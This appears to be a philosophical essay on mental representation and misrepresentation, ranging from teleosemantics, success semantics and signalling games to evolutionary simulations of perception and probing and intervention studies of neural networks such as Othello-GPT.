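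Suppose that our ancestors lived among objects that really had the simple colours, and that these colours then disappeared. A theory based on function can allow that our experiences of colour would be false for a time and then become true again, because selection would eventually give them a new content if tracking reflected light kept helping people survive.

### Whether tracking theories need to allow it

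Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that theories based on function can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation. A cockroach flees whenever air moves fast enough past the fine hairs at its rear, so most of its alarms are probably false. A toad raised in a laboratory on moving pellets may misrepresent them as flies all its life. These theories exclude only cases in which a state represents one property but a different property explains why selection favoured the state. Artiga argues that this exclusion is not a defect, because it merely restates the theory.

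Mendelovici answers with the example of a theory on which people imagine something if and only if it is true. This theory immediately implies that she can predict the future by imagining it, which is still unacceptable. She is right that a theory's consequences can be objectionable even when they are obvious. But we also need an independent reason to think that clean cases are possible, and she offers two.

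The first example concerns heaviness. A dictionary with a mass of 1.5 kilograms weighs about 15 newtons on Earth and about 2.4 on the Moon. Someone might recognise it in the dark by lifting it, but wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the Moon. Mendelovici suggests that the feeling of heaviness tracks a relation between the dictionary and the Earth but presents a property of the dictionary alone. On her account, the tracking explains why the person can recognise the dictionary, and the false presentation explains the bad inference. However, a tracking theorist can say that the feeling correctly represents the dictionary's weight and that the person has a false belief that weight is the same everywhere. Mendelovici accepts that other explanations are possible, and objects only to a theory of representation that rules hers out before anyone has looked at the evidence.

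Her second reason is that tracking theories make it too easy to prove that colours exist. We have experiences of redness, and they are useful to us in much the same way as they were to our ancestors. Given a tracking theory, these facts imply that some things are or were red. But presumably we would have to examine tomatoes to find out whether they are red.

Artiga accepts the inference and thinks it is harmless, because on his theory scientists have to find out what an experience of redness represents. If they find that it represents a way of reflecting light, the proof shows only that tomatoes reflect light in that way, which people who deny that there are colours already believe. The remaining disagreement is over whether the experience also presents something simpler that tomatoes lack.

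Mendelovici thinks introspection gives fairly good evidence that what a colour experience presents differs from what it tracks, and that the role of colour experiences in reasoning may do so too. For example, people infer that a red thing isn't green, and judge that red is more like orange than like blue. The evidence from reasoning is weak, because states that track reflected light could support the same inferences. So her argument depends mostly on introspection, which Artiga doesn't trust to reveal content.

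A compromise would give the experience two contents, one true of how the tomato reflects light and another that falsely attributes a simple colour to it. Mendelovici objects that the experience would then no longer be purely a case of misrepresentation, since it would also represent something correctly. But the compromise fits Kriegel's distinction well.

### What the envatted brain gets wrong

In his brain-in-a-vat case, Kriegel assumes that an experience can stay the same while everything outside the brain changes. Dretske came to explain phenomenal character itself in terms of tracking, and Masciari (2023), in *Subjectivity and Cognitive Science*, also defends a reductive account of consciousness based on representation. If phenomenal character depends on the right history of tracking, a brain that has never had any contact with apples doesn't have the experience Kriegel describes. Kriegel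 appeals to the links scientists have found between experiences and brain activity, but they found those links in people with bodies and histories, so the evidence doesn't show that brain activity alone would be enough.

David Papineau avoids this dispute. He accepts that the envatted brain could have the same experience as someone looking at an apple, but denies that the experience presents anything beyond itself. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (2023), he calls such states "representationally dumb" in themselves, like marks on paper that might have meant something else or nothing. In his view, experiences get their truth conditions from their links with the environment. If a computer stimulates the brain, the brain's experience of a yellow ball is true whenever the computer is in the state that normally causes that experience, and even the brain's thought that it isn't a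 brain in a vat is true.

This seems wrong to Mendelovici, since the brain is badly mistaken about its situation. Papineau shares the intuition but asks what it would take for the world to match the experience. He doesn't think things outside the mind can resemble the elements of an experience in any basic way. If the experience were instead true of whatever has the power to cause it, the brain would still be right, because the computer has that power.

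Kriegel's concession about apples leads to the same difficulty. If "apple-looking" means having the power to cause such experiences, then S1 is apple-looking, and the brain's experience presents what it tracks. If "apple-looking" means being round and red, he needs to explain how the experience can present roundness to a brain that has never dealt with anything round. Papineau's challenge shows that there is no good theory of how experiences present things, but they may still do so.

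Even if a state presents something to its subject, what it presents may not be content that can be true or false. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, distinguishes what someone thinks or experiences from the conditions under which her state is true. Many philosophers assume that the first determines the second, but Mendelovici calls this "a substantive claim". On Papineau's view, the claim is false because truth conditions come from tracking and function, not from how things seem. Someone could therefore separate how things seem from tracking and still hold that a single relation explains both tracking and truth.

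### Beliefs that present nothing

The driver listens to the radio as she crosses the moor and doesn't think about petrol. She still believes she has enough to get home, which is why she doesn't turn back. Her belief is true or false the whole time, although it isn't presenting anything to her. The same goes for most of what anyone believes at a given moment.

The proposal inspired by Searle would count her belief as representing petrol because it could become conscious. This seems to get the explanation backwards, since the belief keeps her driving now, whether or not it comes to mind. On Loar's approach, the belief might represent petrol because it is connected with experiences, such as seeing the gauge. That is more plausible, but then its tracking and its connections largely explain what it represents, and phenomenal character contributes only indirectly.

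Perhaps subjective representation covers only conscious thoughts. But it isn't obvious that even these have a phenomenal character of their own, apart from the words and images that go with them. Suppose the driver says to herself, "The bank is closed." She may be thinking of a riverside path or of the place where she keeps her money. If the two thoughts feel the same, phenomenal character can't explain which one she is having. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality has to find a difference in how they feel or accept that something else determines their content.

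Mendelovici's argument applies to such thoughts more easily, because it doesn't always depend on how a state feels. She suggests that if nothing is right or wrong, then people's judgements that murder is wrong are always false, though people make them reliably. A tracking theory would have difficulty explaining how these judgements can be about wrongness. But an expressivist would say that they aren't meant to track anything and needn't be false. Their role in inference could also explain their content without appeal to phenomenal character.

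In an earlier paper, *Personal-Level Representation*, Kriegel (2012) argued that tracking theories are satisfactory for states of the systems inside a person, but not for states of the person herself. The driver's belief about petrol makes it hard to explain that division by what is presented to the subject. The belief is hers, not just a state of her visual system, but she holds it for the whole drive without anything about petrol appearing to her.

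## Whether content can explain the success that helps to fix it

The driver crosses the moor without thinking about petrol and gets home, and the obvious explanation is that her belief about the petrol was true. Theories like Millikan's and Papineau's make this explanation look suspicious, because they define a state's content as the condition that accounts for the success of acting on it. With that definition, the explanation becomes that she got home because the condition under which such beliefs get people home was present. This seems no better than the claim of the doctor Molière mocked for saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a power to make people sleep.

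One way to avoid an empty explanation is to name the condition the success depended on. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is empty, but "A short circuit caused the fire" is informative, even if the short circuit was the cause. "She got home because there was enough petrol in the tank" is also a good explanation. But this explanation mentions neither truth nor content, so a defender of content has to find something that content explains and the petrol alone doesn't.

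### Success semantics

In 1927 Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken could count as believing that a kind of caterpillar is poisonous if unpleasant experiences had taught it to leave them alone. Its belief is true if leaving them alone is useful, which it is only if they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte defended a theory of this kind in 1990 under the name "success semantics". Papineau gives the general formula in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, and it amounts to this:

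*A belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief satisfy the desires behind them.*

Suppose the driver's car is at the garage and she has to take the bus. She is in a belief state, B, and we want to infer its content from what it makes her do.

| What she wants | What she does in state B | When she succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| To catch the bus | Waits at the stop from 7.55 to 8.05 | The bus leaves between 7.55 and 8.05 |
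| To avoid a neighbour who takes that bus | Walks past the stop at 8.01 | The bus leaves before 8.01 |
| To give the neighbour a letter before he goes | Reaches the stop at 7.59 | The bus leaves after 7.59 |

A single desire only loosely fixes the content of B, since she would catch any bus that left within those ten minutes. But all three actions succeed only if the bus leaves between 7.59 and 8.01, so B is the belief that it leaves at eight, or close to it.

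The table takes her desires as given. If we see her reach the stop at 8.10, she may have wanted to catch the bus and been wrong about the time, or she may have wanted to miss it and been right. The formula fits both descriptions. We could add that a desire's object is whatever results from acting on it when the beliefs involved are true, but Papineau compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns. Even if we knew every success and failure, we could assign different referents to her concepts. Her concept of the bus could refer to its driver, and her concept of leaving at eight could apply to anyone who drives a bus that leaves at eight. If we reinterpreted her desires to match, every action would succeed or fail exactly as before.

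Something else must therefore determine what satisfies a desire. Bertrand Russell, and later Whyte, proposed that a desire is satisfied by whatever makes it go away. Papineau objects that eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and that people sometimes stop wanting grapes because they can't reach them. Dretske's account of learning suggests that a desire is satisfied by whatever reinforces the behaviour. But Papineau has made many trips to the corner shop for chocolate and still has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. So he keeps his own view, that a desire is satisfied by the results it has the biological function of producing.

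Truth also enters the formula in two less obvious ways. The woman catches her bus only if her other beliefs, such as where the stop is, are also true, and only if she has reasoned from them validly, that is, in a way that preserves truth. Papineau addresses the first difficulty by working out the truth conditions of all her beliefs together, like simultaneous equations, and the second by giving her capacity for inference a biological function too. Beliefs, desires and inference then depend on each other to perform their functions, as the heart and lungs do. This mutual dependence seems acceptable, because simultaneous equations aren't circular if they contain enough fixed values, and the functions of desires supply some.

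A definition of truth can avoid circularity, though, and still make it empty to explain success by truth.

### Catching the bus without the word "true"

Deflationists about truth think we can explain any success without using the word "true". The woman caught the bus because she thought it left at eight and so got to the stop in time, and it did leave at eight. On this view, "People with true beliefs about buses usually catch them" only summarizes a long list of such cases.

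Philip Kitcher replied that the list leaves out the general pattern. People who act on accurate representations succeed again and again, and he thinks we need a correspondence between representations and the world to explain why. Papineau also thinks the list misses a pattern, but he admits that arguments of this kind are notoriously inconclusive.

Suppose two visitors each try to catch forty buses in a month. One has this year's timetable and catches 38, while the other has last year's and catches 15. A deflationist can correctly explain each of the eighty attempts separately, but those explanations don't let us predict how either visitor would have done with the buses she never tried. We can predict that if we know that the first timetable matches the actual departures and the second often doesn't.

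The deflationist can put this without the word "true" by saying that each bus leaves at the time its entry gives. But "the time its entry gives" already relies on a relation between marks on paper and times of day. Likewise, saying that the woman *thought that the bus left at eight* already gives her belief a content. We can avoid this for one success by saying only that state B sent her to the stop at 7.55 and that the bus left at eight. But to explain her record with many buses, we need a rule that pairs B with eight o'clock and her other states with other times. So a deflationist who does without a substantial property of truth still needs the relation that gives the states their content.

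### One mechanism and many starting points

Shea finds the same kind of pattern within a single animal. In *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (2024), he asks why there are creatures whose successes and failures we can explain by representation. He answers that once selection or learning has preserved an outcome, animals often come to produce it more robustly, from more starting points and despite more disturbances. One common way to do this is to use inner states that stand in reliable relations to things outside the animal.

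Suppose a bird returns to its nest from twenty different places. A different chain of causes from its eyes to its wings explains each flight. But on every flight, an inner state matches the direction of the nest and the bird flies in the direction that this state indicates. We can recognise success without mentioning content, by checking whether the bird reaches its nest. The explanation that it arrived *because* the state was correct also isn't empty, since it could be false. A gust of wind might have blown a lost bird home.

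As with the monkeys' alarms, content doesn't settle how often a state is correct. Other things can matter too, as in an example Shea gives in reply to Christie, Brusse and colleagues, who had argued that a trait's useful effects seldom explain why it evolved. In the finches they discuss, red-headed birds fight for nest holes and black-headed birds give way. Shea imagines a state that helps to trigger a red-headed bird's attack. Attacking benefited its ancestors only when the rival was passive, so the state represents a passive rival.

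The standard model of such contests lets us calculate how often the state is correct. Suppose a bird gains 4 units from winning a nest hole and loses 10 units when it loses a fight. Selection balances the population when the proportion of aggressive birds equals the gain divided by the loss, which is 40%. An attacker then meets a passive rival 60% of the time, so the state is correct 60% of the time. If a bird lost 20 units in a defeat, only 20% of the birds would be aggressive, and the state would be correct 80% of the time. Its content would be the same in both populations. Shea accepts that content captures only the successes in a trait's evolutionary history and the conditions that made them possible.

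### Egan's mathematics and its gloss

Egan would explain robust success without appealing to everyday content. One of her examples is Shadmehr and Wise's theory of how people reach for things, which has three steps. The brain computes the hand's position from the angles of the joints and other signals from the body, subtracts this from the position of the target, and converts the difference into changes in the joint angles. The second step is:

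target position − hand position = difference

Suppose that the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (35, 50), in centimetres to the right and forwards. Subtracting the hand's position from the cup's gives (25, 30), so the hand has to move 25 centimetres to the right and 30 forwards. Egan points out that a sailor could use the same subtraction to find buried treasure, if he knew the distance and direction of both his ship and the treasure from his home port. The mathematical description doesn't depend on what the mechanism is used for, so a mechanism would still subtract in surroundings where this didn't help its owner.

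In Egan's view, a computational theory proper has the function computed, the processes that compute it, and an "ecological component" that describes how inner states normally vary with things in the environment. Together they explain how we manage to pick up cups. Saying that a state represents the cup's position adds what she calls an "intentional gloss". The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain and helps us follow what happens inside the system. Early in research, it can also stand in for a part of the theory that nobody has worked out yet.

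The circularity charge doesn't affect Frances Egan's view, because she doesn't think success fixes content. She thinks theorists choose the content that suits their purposes. In her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she also denies that representing requires a substantive relation between a state and what it is about.

But suppose someone puts on glasses that shift everything she sees 10 centimetres to the right. The cup is still at (35, 50), but her brain estimates that it is at (45, 50). Her hand hasn't moved, and if she still feels it in the right place, the subtraction gives (35, 30) and she misses the cup by 10 centimetres. The ecological component explains the miss, because a state that normally occurs when a cup is at 45 has occurred when one is at 35. The subtraction doesn't explain it, because it was done correctly. A defender of function-based content would call this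 misrepresentation, and the error is the same size as the miss.

Egan and Shea both think that a relation to the environment helps to explain success, but they disagree about whether that relation picks out a single content. The state that varies with the cup also varies with the pattern of light on the retina, and Egan thinks we choose the cup as the content because we want to explain grasping. Shea can reply that grasping isn't just something that interests us, because evolution and learning have preserved it. That reply is convincing for the cup but less so for the frog, where Egan would describe the signal as being about flies to explain how frogs survive, and about small dark things to explain how they see.

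Knoll adopts Pylyshyn's Razor, the rule that we should leave content out of an explanation if the explanation is just as powerful without it. By that rule, Egan is right about the subtraction. Her case about the miss is weaker, because we can't say how far off the estimate is unless we pair it with a position in the room.

### A display that is false half the time

The relation in Egan's ecological component depends on how often things go together, while Shea's also depends on what has kept a system in use. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, define a kind of content for each relation. They use a type of game, devised by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who can see only the signal, then acts, and each player's payoff depends on the act and the state.

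A signal's *informational content* is the list of probabilities of the possible states, given the signal, as long as the signal changes at least one of them. *Functional content* exists only when selection is holding the system at an equilibrium. To find it, we first work out a baseline, which is what each party would get on average if the receiver ignored the signals and always did the same thing, whichever was best. We then look for states in which the receiver's response to the signal leaves both parties above their baselines. When the receiver always responds in the same way, each such state has the weight:

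probability of the state given the signal × the smaller of the two parties' gains

We scale the weights so that they add up to 1.

In one game, males display to females. The payoffs before the cost of displaying are:

| | Female mates | Female refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality male | 2 to him, 2 to her | 1 to each |
| Low-quality male | 2 to him, 0 to her | 1 to each |

Displaying lowers a high-quality male's payoff by ¼ and a low-quality male's by ½. If a quarter of the males are high-quality, there is an equilibrium in which every high-quality male and a third of the low-quality males display, and females accept half the males that display and none of the others. Out of 200 males, 50 are high-quality and all of them display, as do 50 of the 150 low-quality males. A displaying male is therefore as likely to be low-quality as high-quality, so the display's informational content is (0.5,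 0.5).

The display's functional content differs from its informational content. A female who ignored displays would do best to refuse everyone, so the baseline is 1 for each party. When a female mates with a high-quality male that has displayed, she gets 2 and he gets 1¾. When she mates with a low-quality male that has displayed, he gets 1½ but she gets nothing. The functional content is therefore (1, 0), or in words, "high-quality male". Females accept 50 of the 100 displays, and about 25 of those come from low-quality males. Shea and colleagues count these as deception, because the display is false and it benefits the male at the female's expense. Informational content can't support this verdict, because the display doesn't rule out either kind of male.

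Yet a female who accepts a displaying male gets an average payoff of 1, the same as if she refused him. The display's functional content explains why some matings turn out well for her. But at this equilibrium, responding to displays is no better on average than ignoring them, so there is no advantage for that content to explain. We need the probabilities to work out her average payoff.

Functional content can be false, but it is open to the circularity charge because it is defined in terms of payoffs and so can't independently explain them. Informational content would be the same even if receivers responded to every signal with the worst possible act, so it can help explain payoffs without circularity. However, it can never be false, because it gives a probability of zero only to states in which the sender never sends the signal.

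Functional content also gives an odd result in a game with three equally likely states and only two signals. The sender uses the first signal for states 1 and 2, and the response gives both parties a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The baseline is also 4. Since the payoff in state 2 doesn't exceed it, the signal's functional content is state 1 alone. Shea and colleagues don't describe this signal as false, but their definition seems to make it false whenever the world is in state 2, although both parties want the same thing and no better code is available. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1, the content would be about (0.97, 0.03, 0), or "state 1 or state 2", and the signal would always be true. The weights change only slightly between the two cases, so they are a better guide than the verbal summary. Shea and colleagues present their definition as provisional, and admit that it assigns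 no content in some systems where everyone does worse than they would without signals.

### Perception tuned to payoffs

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman questions whether accurate perception explains success. Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue that something's benefit to an organism depends on that organism, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the world. Selection should therefore favour perceptions that reflect payoffs over perceptions that reflect how things are. Hoffman, Singh and Mark report evolutionary games and simulations in *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* in which payoff-based perceptions can drive accurate ones to extinction.

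Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain how such simulations work. A resource comes in amounts from 1 to 11, and an agent sees every amount as either red or green. In their example, the payoffs are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, so middling amounts are best. A perceptual system counts as accurate if each colour covers one unbroken stretch of amounts. A system tuned to these payoffs might instead show 4 to 8 as green and both ends as red. We can compare the average payoffs:

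| | Accurate: 1–6 red, 7–11 green | Tuned: 4–8 green, the rest red |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of red | 11 | 4 |
| Average payoff of green | 9.2 | 17.6 |

An agent with the accurate system does best by choosing red and gets 11 on average, while an agent with the tuned system chooses green and gets 17.6.

Hoffman has also helped to prove a general theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), which assumes that perceiving involves inferring the state of the world, and compares two strategies. One estimates the true state, while the other maximises the expected payoff and does consistently better. This is unsurprising in the case of the monkeys' alarm. After a call, there is most likely no predator, so monkeys that acted on the likeliest state would never run, and they would lose far more than monkeys that heeded the alarm. But heeding the alarm works better only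 because a call makes a predator more likely, so the strategy of maximising payoff depends on tracking.

The tuned agent also doesn't have to be wrong about anything. Whenever it sees green, the amount is between 4 and 8. If its green state has the content "a middling amount", as success semantics would suggest, then the state is true and its truth explains why choosing green succeeds. The agent's perception doesn't preserve the order of the amounts, since 3 and 9 look the same to it. These simulations therefore test whether perception preserves the structure of the world, not whether perceptual states are true. They also can't support Hoffman's more radical suggestion that space and time may have little basis in reality, because the simulated world has a real order on which the payoffs depend.

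### When goals change

The agents in the earlier simulations had only one goal. Berke and colleagues give the example of a frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs but finds its best food in fresh water. If its vision were tuned to the needs of its eggs, very fresh and very salty pools would look the same, so its vision would not help it choose between them when looking for food.

We can add a second goal to the earlier example, finding food, with payoffs that fall steadily from 20 for an amount of 1 to 0 for an amount of 11. The tuned agent then gets 10 on average whichever colour it chooses, while the accurate agent gets 15 by choosing red. If each agent pursues both goals once, the tuned agent still has the higher average total, 27.6 to 26. If they look for food twice for every time they lay eggs, the accurate agent has the higher total, 41 to 37.6.

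Berke and colleagues left out payoffs that only rise or only fall, because these trivially favour accuracy. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents with random perceptual systems, and only about 1% of the possible systems are accurate. In each generation the agents made 100 choices, and those with higher total payoffs tended to leave more offspring. Offspring inherited their parent's system, but each of its 11 colours had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching.

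After 1,500 generations with a single payoff function, an accurate system was the most common in only 8% of the simulations. With five payoff functions the figure was 12%, with 200 it was more than half, and with 2,000 it was 97%. How much the functions differed also mattered. In a second set of simulations with just two payoff functions, accurate systems were the most common in about 10% of runs when the functions were almost identical, in 91% when they overlapped by about half, and in every run when they overlapped by about a tenth.

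These results also depend on assumptions, most importantly that the agents can't see things differently when their goals change, although they always know which goal they have and can act accordingly. Psychologists disagree about whether human perception is independent of people's goals. The simulations also assume that similar amounts have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues expect their result to extend to richer kinds of perception only if an agent has many more tasks than dimensions it can perceive. They allow that Hoffman may be right about an animal with very few goals, such as a dung beetle.

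Hoffman and Singh acknowledged that organisms may have many goals, but saw no principled reason for this to favour accuracy. The simulations suggest a reason, because a state tuned to a single payoff is of little use for a goal with different payoffs, whereas a state that preserves the order of things in the world can serve both goals. In the bus example, the woman's belief likewise helped her to catch the bus, avoid her neighbour and deliver a letter, and the only thing that made all three actions succeed was the time the bus left. As a state serves more goals, any one payoff explains less of its usefulness, and we have more need to mention what the state is about.

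### Reliability and the driver's belief

Of the three questions about reliability, content is most useful for answering why a correct state helps its user to succeed. The driver got home because there was enough petrol, but the petrol alone doesn't explain why she drove past the petrol station today and would have stopped if the tank had been nearly empty. To explain that, we have to pair her possible beliefs with amounts of petrol. This pairing is a general rule, and whether today's belief matches today's petrol is a further fact, so the explanation isn't circular even if past successes helped to establish the rule.

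We also know from its content that her belief is wrong if she has too little petrol to get home. But the content doesn't explain why the belief has that standard and not another. Teleosemanticists appeal to function to explain this, and Egan appeals to the interests of theorists. A theorist who explains the standard by past successes can't use content to explain why those same successes gave the state its content. The theorist can explain the first of those successes only by the match between the state and the world.

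Content doesn't explain how the driver's beliefs about petrol came to be reliable. Past successes can explain why she still trusts the gauge, just as they can explain why bees still dance. But how often a state is correct also depends on facts that its content leaves out, such as how bad it is for a finch to lose a fight.

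## Evidence of tracking inside trained neural networks

Researchers can read and overwrite every number inside an artificial neural network. This lets them do almost the equivalent of changing how much petrol the driver believes she has and seeing whether she stops at the next station, which nobody can do with her brain. Such experiments can show which internal states track something and which of them affect what the network does. Establishing what the states are about is harder, especially in networks that have learned only from text.

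### Reading and changing a network's state

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a number from the numbers in the layer before, and training gradually adjusts the weights in these calculations. In a language model, the input is text divided into tokens (words or parts of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next.

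A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for a particular input. A layer with 512 units produces 512 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space.

A probe is a second, smaller program that works out some property of the input from the activation vector alone. Researchers run the network on inputs whose properties they already know, record the vectors and train the probe on them, leaving the network as it was. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes a linear probe, the simplest common kind, which calculates:

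p = softmax(W*h* + b)

Here *h* is the activation vector, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. W*h* + b gives a score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding imagines the language model BERT judging whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. If the relevant layer had only two units and its vector for "waltzes" was (0, 1), a probe might calculate the noun score as 1.5 times the first number minus the second, and the verb score as half the first number. The scores would be −1 for noun and 0 for verb, which softmax converts to a 73% probability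 of a verb.

The researcher can now change the vector to (2, 1). The scores become 2 for noun and 1 for verb, so the probe gives a 73% probability of a noun. If BERT now accepts the sentence, that is evidence that the original vector led it to treat the word as a verb. If BERT still rejects it, that explanation is probably wrong, even if the probe classified the vector correctly.

### Information, usability and use

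In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels at which scientists talk about representation. At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that the rest of the system could use. At the third, the state must actually affect what happens downstream.

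Evidence that a network merely contains information about a property of its input is easy to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a network's vectors and a property of the text. By this measure, no layer could improve on the unprocessed text, because a layer that works only from a sentence can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does.

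The layers can improve the format of the information. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object someone is looking at, but extracting it takes a lot of processing. Later in the visual system, a linear probe can recover it. One more layer of a network could do much the same calculation as a linear probe, so a linear probe's success suggests that the information is usable. A more powerful probe may extract information that the network could not, or learn the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore proposed comparing a probe's score with its score on a control task, which measures how much the probe can memorise.

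Researchers have to intervene on the network to show that it uses the information. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which altering activity in a monkey's brain area MT changes its judgements about which way a field of dots is moving. They also report that probes can decode some information that has no effect on behaviour.

They don't rank the levels. For example, an engineer adapting a network to a new task needs only usable information, whether or not the network used it before. But information that doesn't affect behaviour can't explain why the behaviour succeeds, so anyone who explains a network's success by what it tracks needs evidence from the third level.

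Even that evidence can leave open what is being represented, as the dispute over the frog's visual signal shows. Deleting information from a network raises a similar difficulty. One method, iterative null space projection, repeatedly removes whatever lets a linear probe recover a property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports Harding's argument that this method can't distinguish the property a researcher has in mind from others correlated with it.

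### A state that can be wrong

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for a particular vector to misrepresent the property. A vector misrepresents a property if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had that property when it doesn't. In the waltz example, BERT would process a noun as a verb.

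The third criterion adds something that information can't supply, because a systematically reversed signal carries as much information as a correct one. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that the first level gives no basis for calling a state wrong. At the second level, a state can be wrong relative to a task. At the third, if someone reaches for a cup and misses, we can look for the state that produced the reach and ask where the cup would have to be for the reach to succeed.

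*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion. It argues that representations which are mostly inaccurate can still produce robust success, so neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The monkeys' alarms support the premise, since they were useful although most were false. But the criterion requires only that error be possible, not that errors always cause failure. A general test for internal representations may not need the criterion, but the criterion is essential for asking whether a state has content that can be true or false.

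### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known experiment that combines probes with interventions uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. This can happen to the same disc many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of each disc.

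Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move from such lists. Each token named a square, such as E6. The network had eight layers and used vectors of 512 numbers. The researchers did not give it the rules, the board's layout or the colours of the discs. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

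On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network on data that left out every game that began with it. That network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen.

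They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across the network's layers for linear probes and for nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of their own.

| Network | Illegal top predictions | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
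| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Nearly all the untrained network's predictions are illegal moves, but a probe can still classify about three quarters of the squares from its vectors, because even random calculations preserve something about the moves. The presence of information about the board therefore proves little about whether a network tracks it. The list of moves itself carries complete information about the board, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from it. The trained networks put much more of that information in a form that a fairly simple probe could recover.

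Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this board state to predict moves. Part-way through a game, they adjusted the activation vector in small steps until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They made the same change in each later layer, because those layers otherwise tended to restore the original colour. If the network used the board state, its predictions should now fit the altered board.

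If the altered board had eight legal moves, for instance, they scored the prediction by taking the network's eight most likely moves and adding the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing. Across 1,000 cases, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the altered board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12. Every illegal move in the top eight displaces a legal one, so any case with a mistake has at least two errors, and an average of 0.12 means that at most 6% of the cases contained a mistake.

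In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could never arise in legal play, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is especially impressive because the network could not have learned what to predict from such a position from any game in its training data.

The intervention also produces a clear case of misrepresentation. Suppose E6 is white after the moves so far, but the researchers have changed the vector so that the probe classifies E6 as black. The network then predicts moves that would be legal if E6 were black, and some of them may be illegal in the actual game. The state is wrong because it doesn't match the position, and this mismatch also explains the illegal moves. When the state matches the position, the match explains why the predictions are legal. So in this system a single relation can account for both correctness and success, as the single-notion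 view requires.

This error is artificial. To show that natural errors have the same explanation, researchers could look for illegal predictions made without interference, check whether the probe misclassifies a relevant square, and see whether correcting the vector makes the prediction legal.

### What later Othello studies changed

Li and colleagues' linear probes performed poorly, so they inferred that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues later overturned this conclusion by finding a linear encoding in the network's deeper layers. Nanda's group changed the network's predictions just by shifting its activation vector in the direction that marks a square as occupied by the current player.

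The choice of labels seems to explain the difference. A black disc belongs to the player whose turn it is on one move and to the opponent on the next, and whether a move is legal depends on who owns the discs. A disc's owner may therefore be easy to read from a vector even if its colour isn't. This illustrates a general limitation that Baker and colleagues find at the second level, where results depend on researchers' assumptions about which information matters and how the system could read it.

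*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" (grounding without labelled examples) and a high similarity between the board features that different models learned. This makes it unlikely that the original finding was peculiar to one architecture. However, these results are evidence of what information the models contain and how they organise it, and only interventions can show that a model's predictions depend on that information.

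According to *A Philosophical Introduction*, deeper networks trained on Othello use the board state in their middle layers, but shallow ones don't use it causally. If a shallow network still predicts legal moves, something other than the board state must explain its success.

A network may not need to track the complete board to predict legal moves accurately. The network trained on championship games had a legal move as its top prediction about 95% of the time, although the best probe misclassified 9.4% of the squares, or about six per board. A better probe might have made fewer errors. But to find one legal move, a network needs to identify only an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own discs at the far end. Mistakes elsewhere on the board don't affect whether that move is legal, so a high score for legal moves is weak evidence that the network tracks the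 whole position.

### Words, the world or neither

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something in the network, such as a direction in its activation space, and for what that thing stands for. We learn a lot from the Othello interventions about the thing in the network, but what it stands for is less certain.

The obvious proposal is that the vectors represent the positions of discs, but they could instead represent which tokens can legally follow. The position and whose turn it is together determine those tokens, so a state that tracks the position also tracks the possible continuations of the text. The random games involved no discs, because a program generated the moves, and training rewarded the network only for predicting tokens. A theory based on function might assign the state a content about the position, a content about tokens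 or, if nothing favours either, no definite content.

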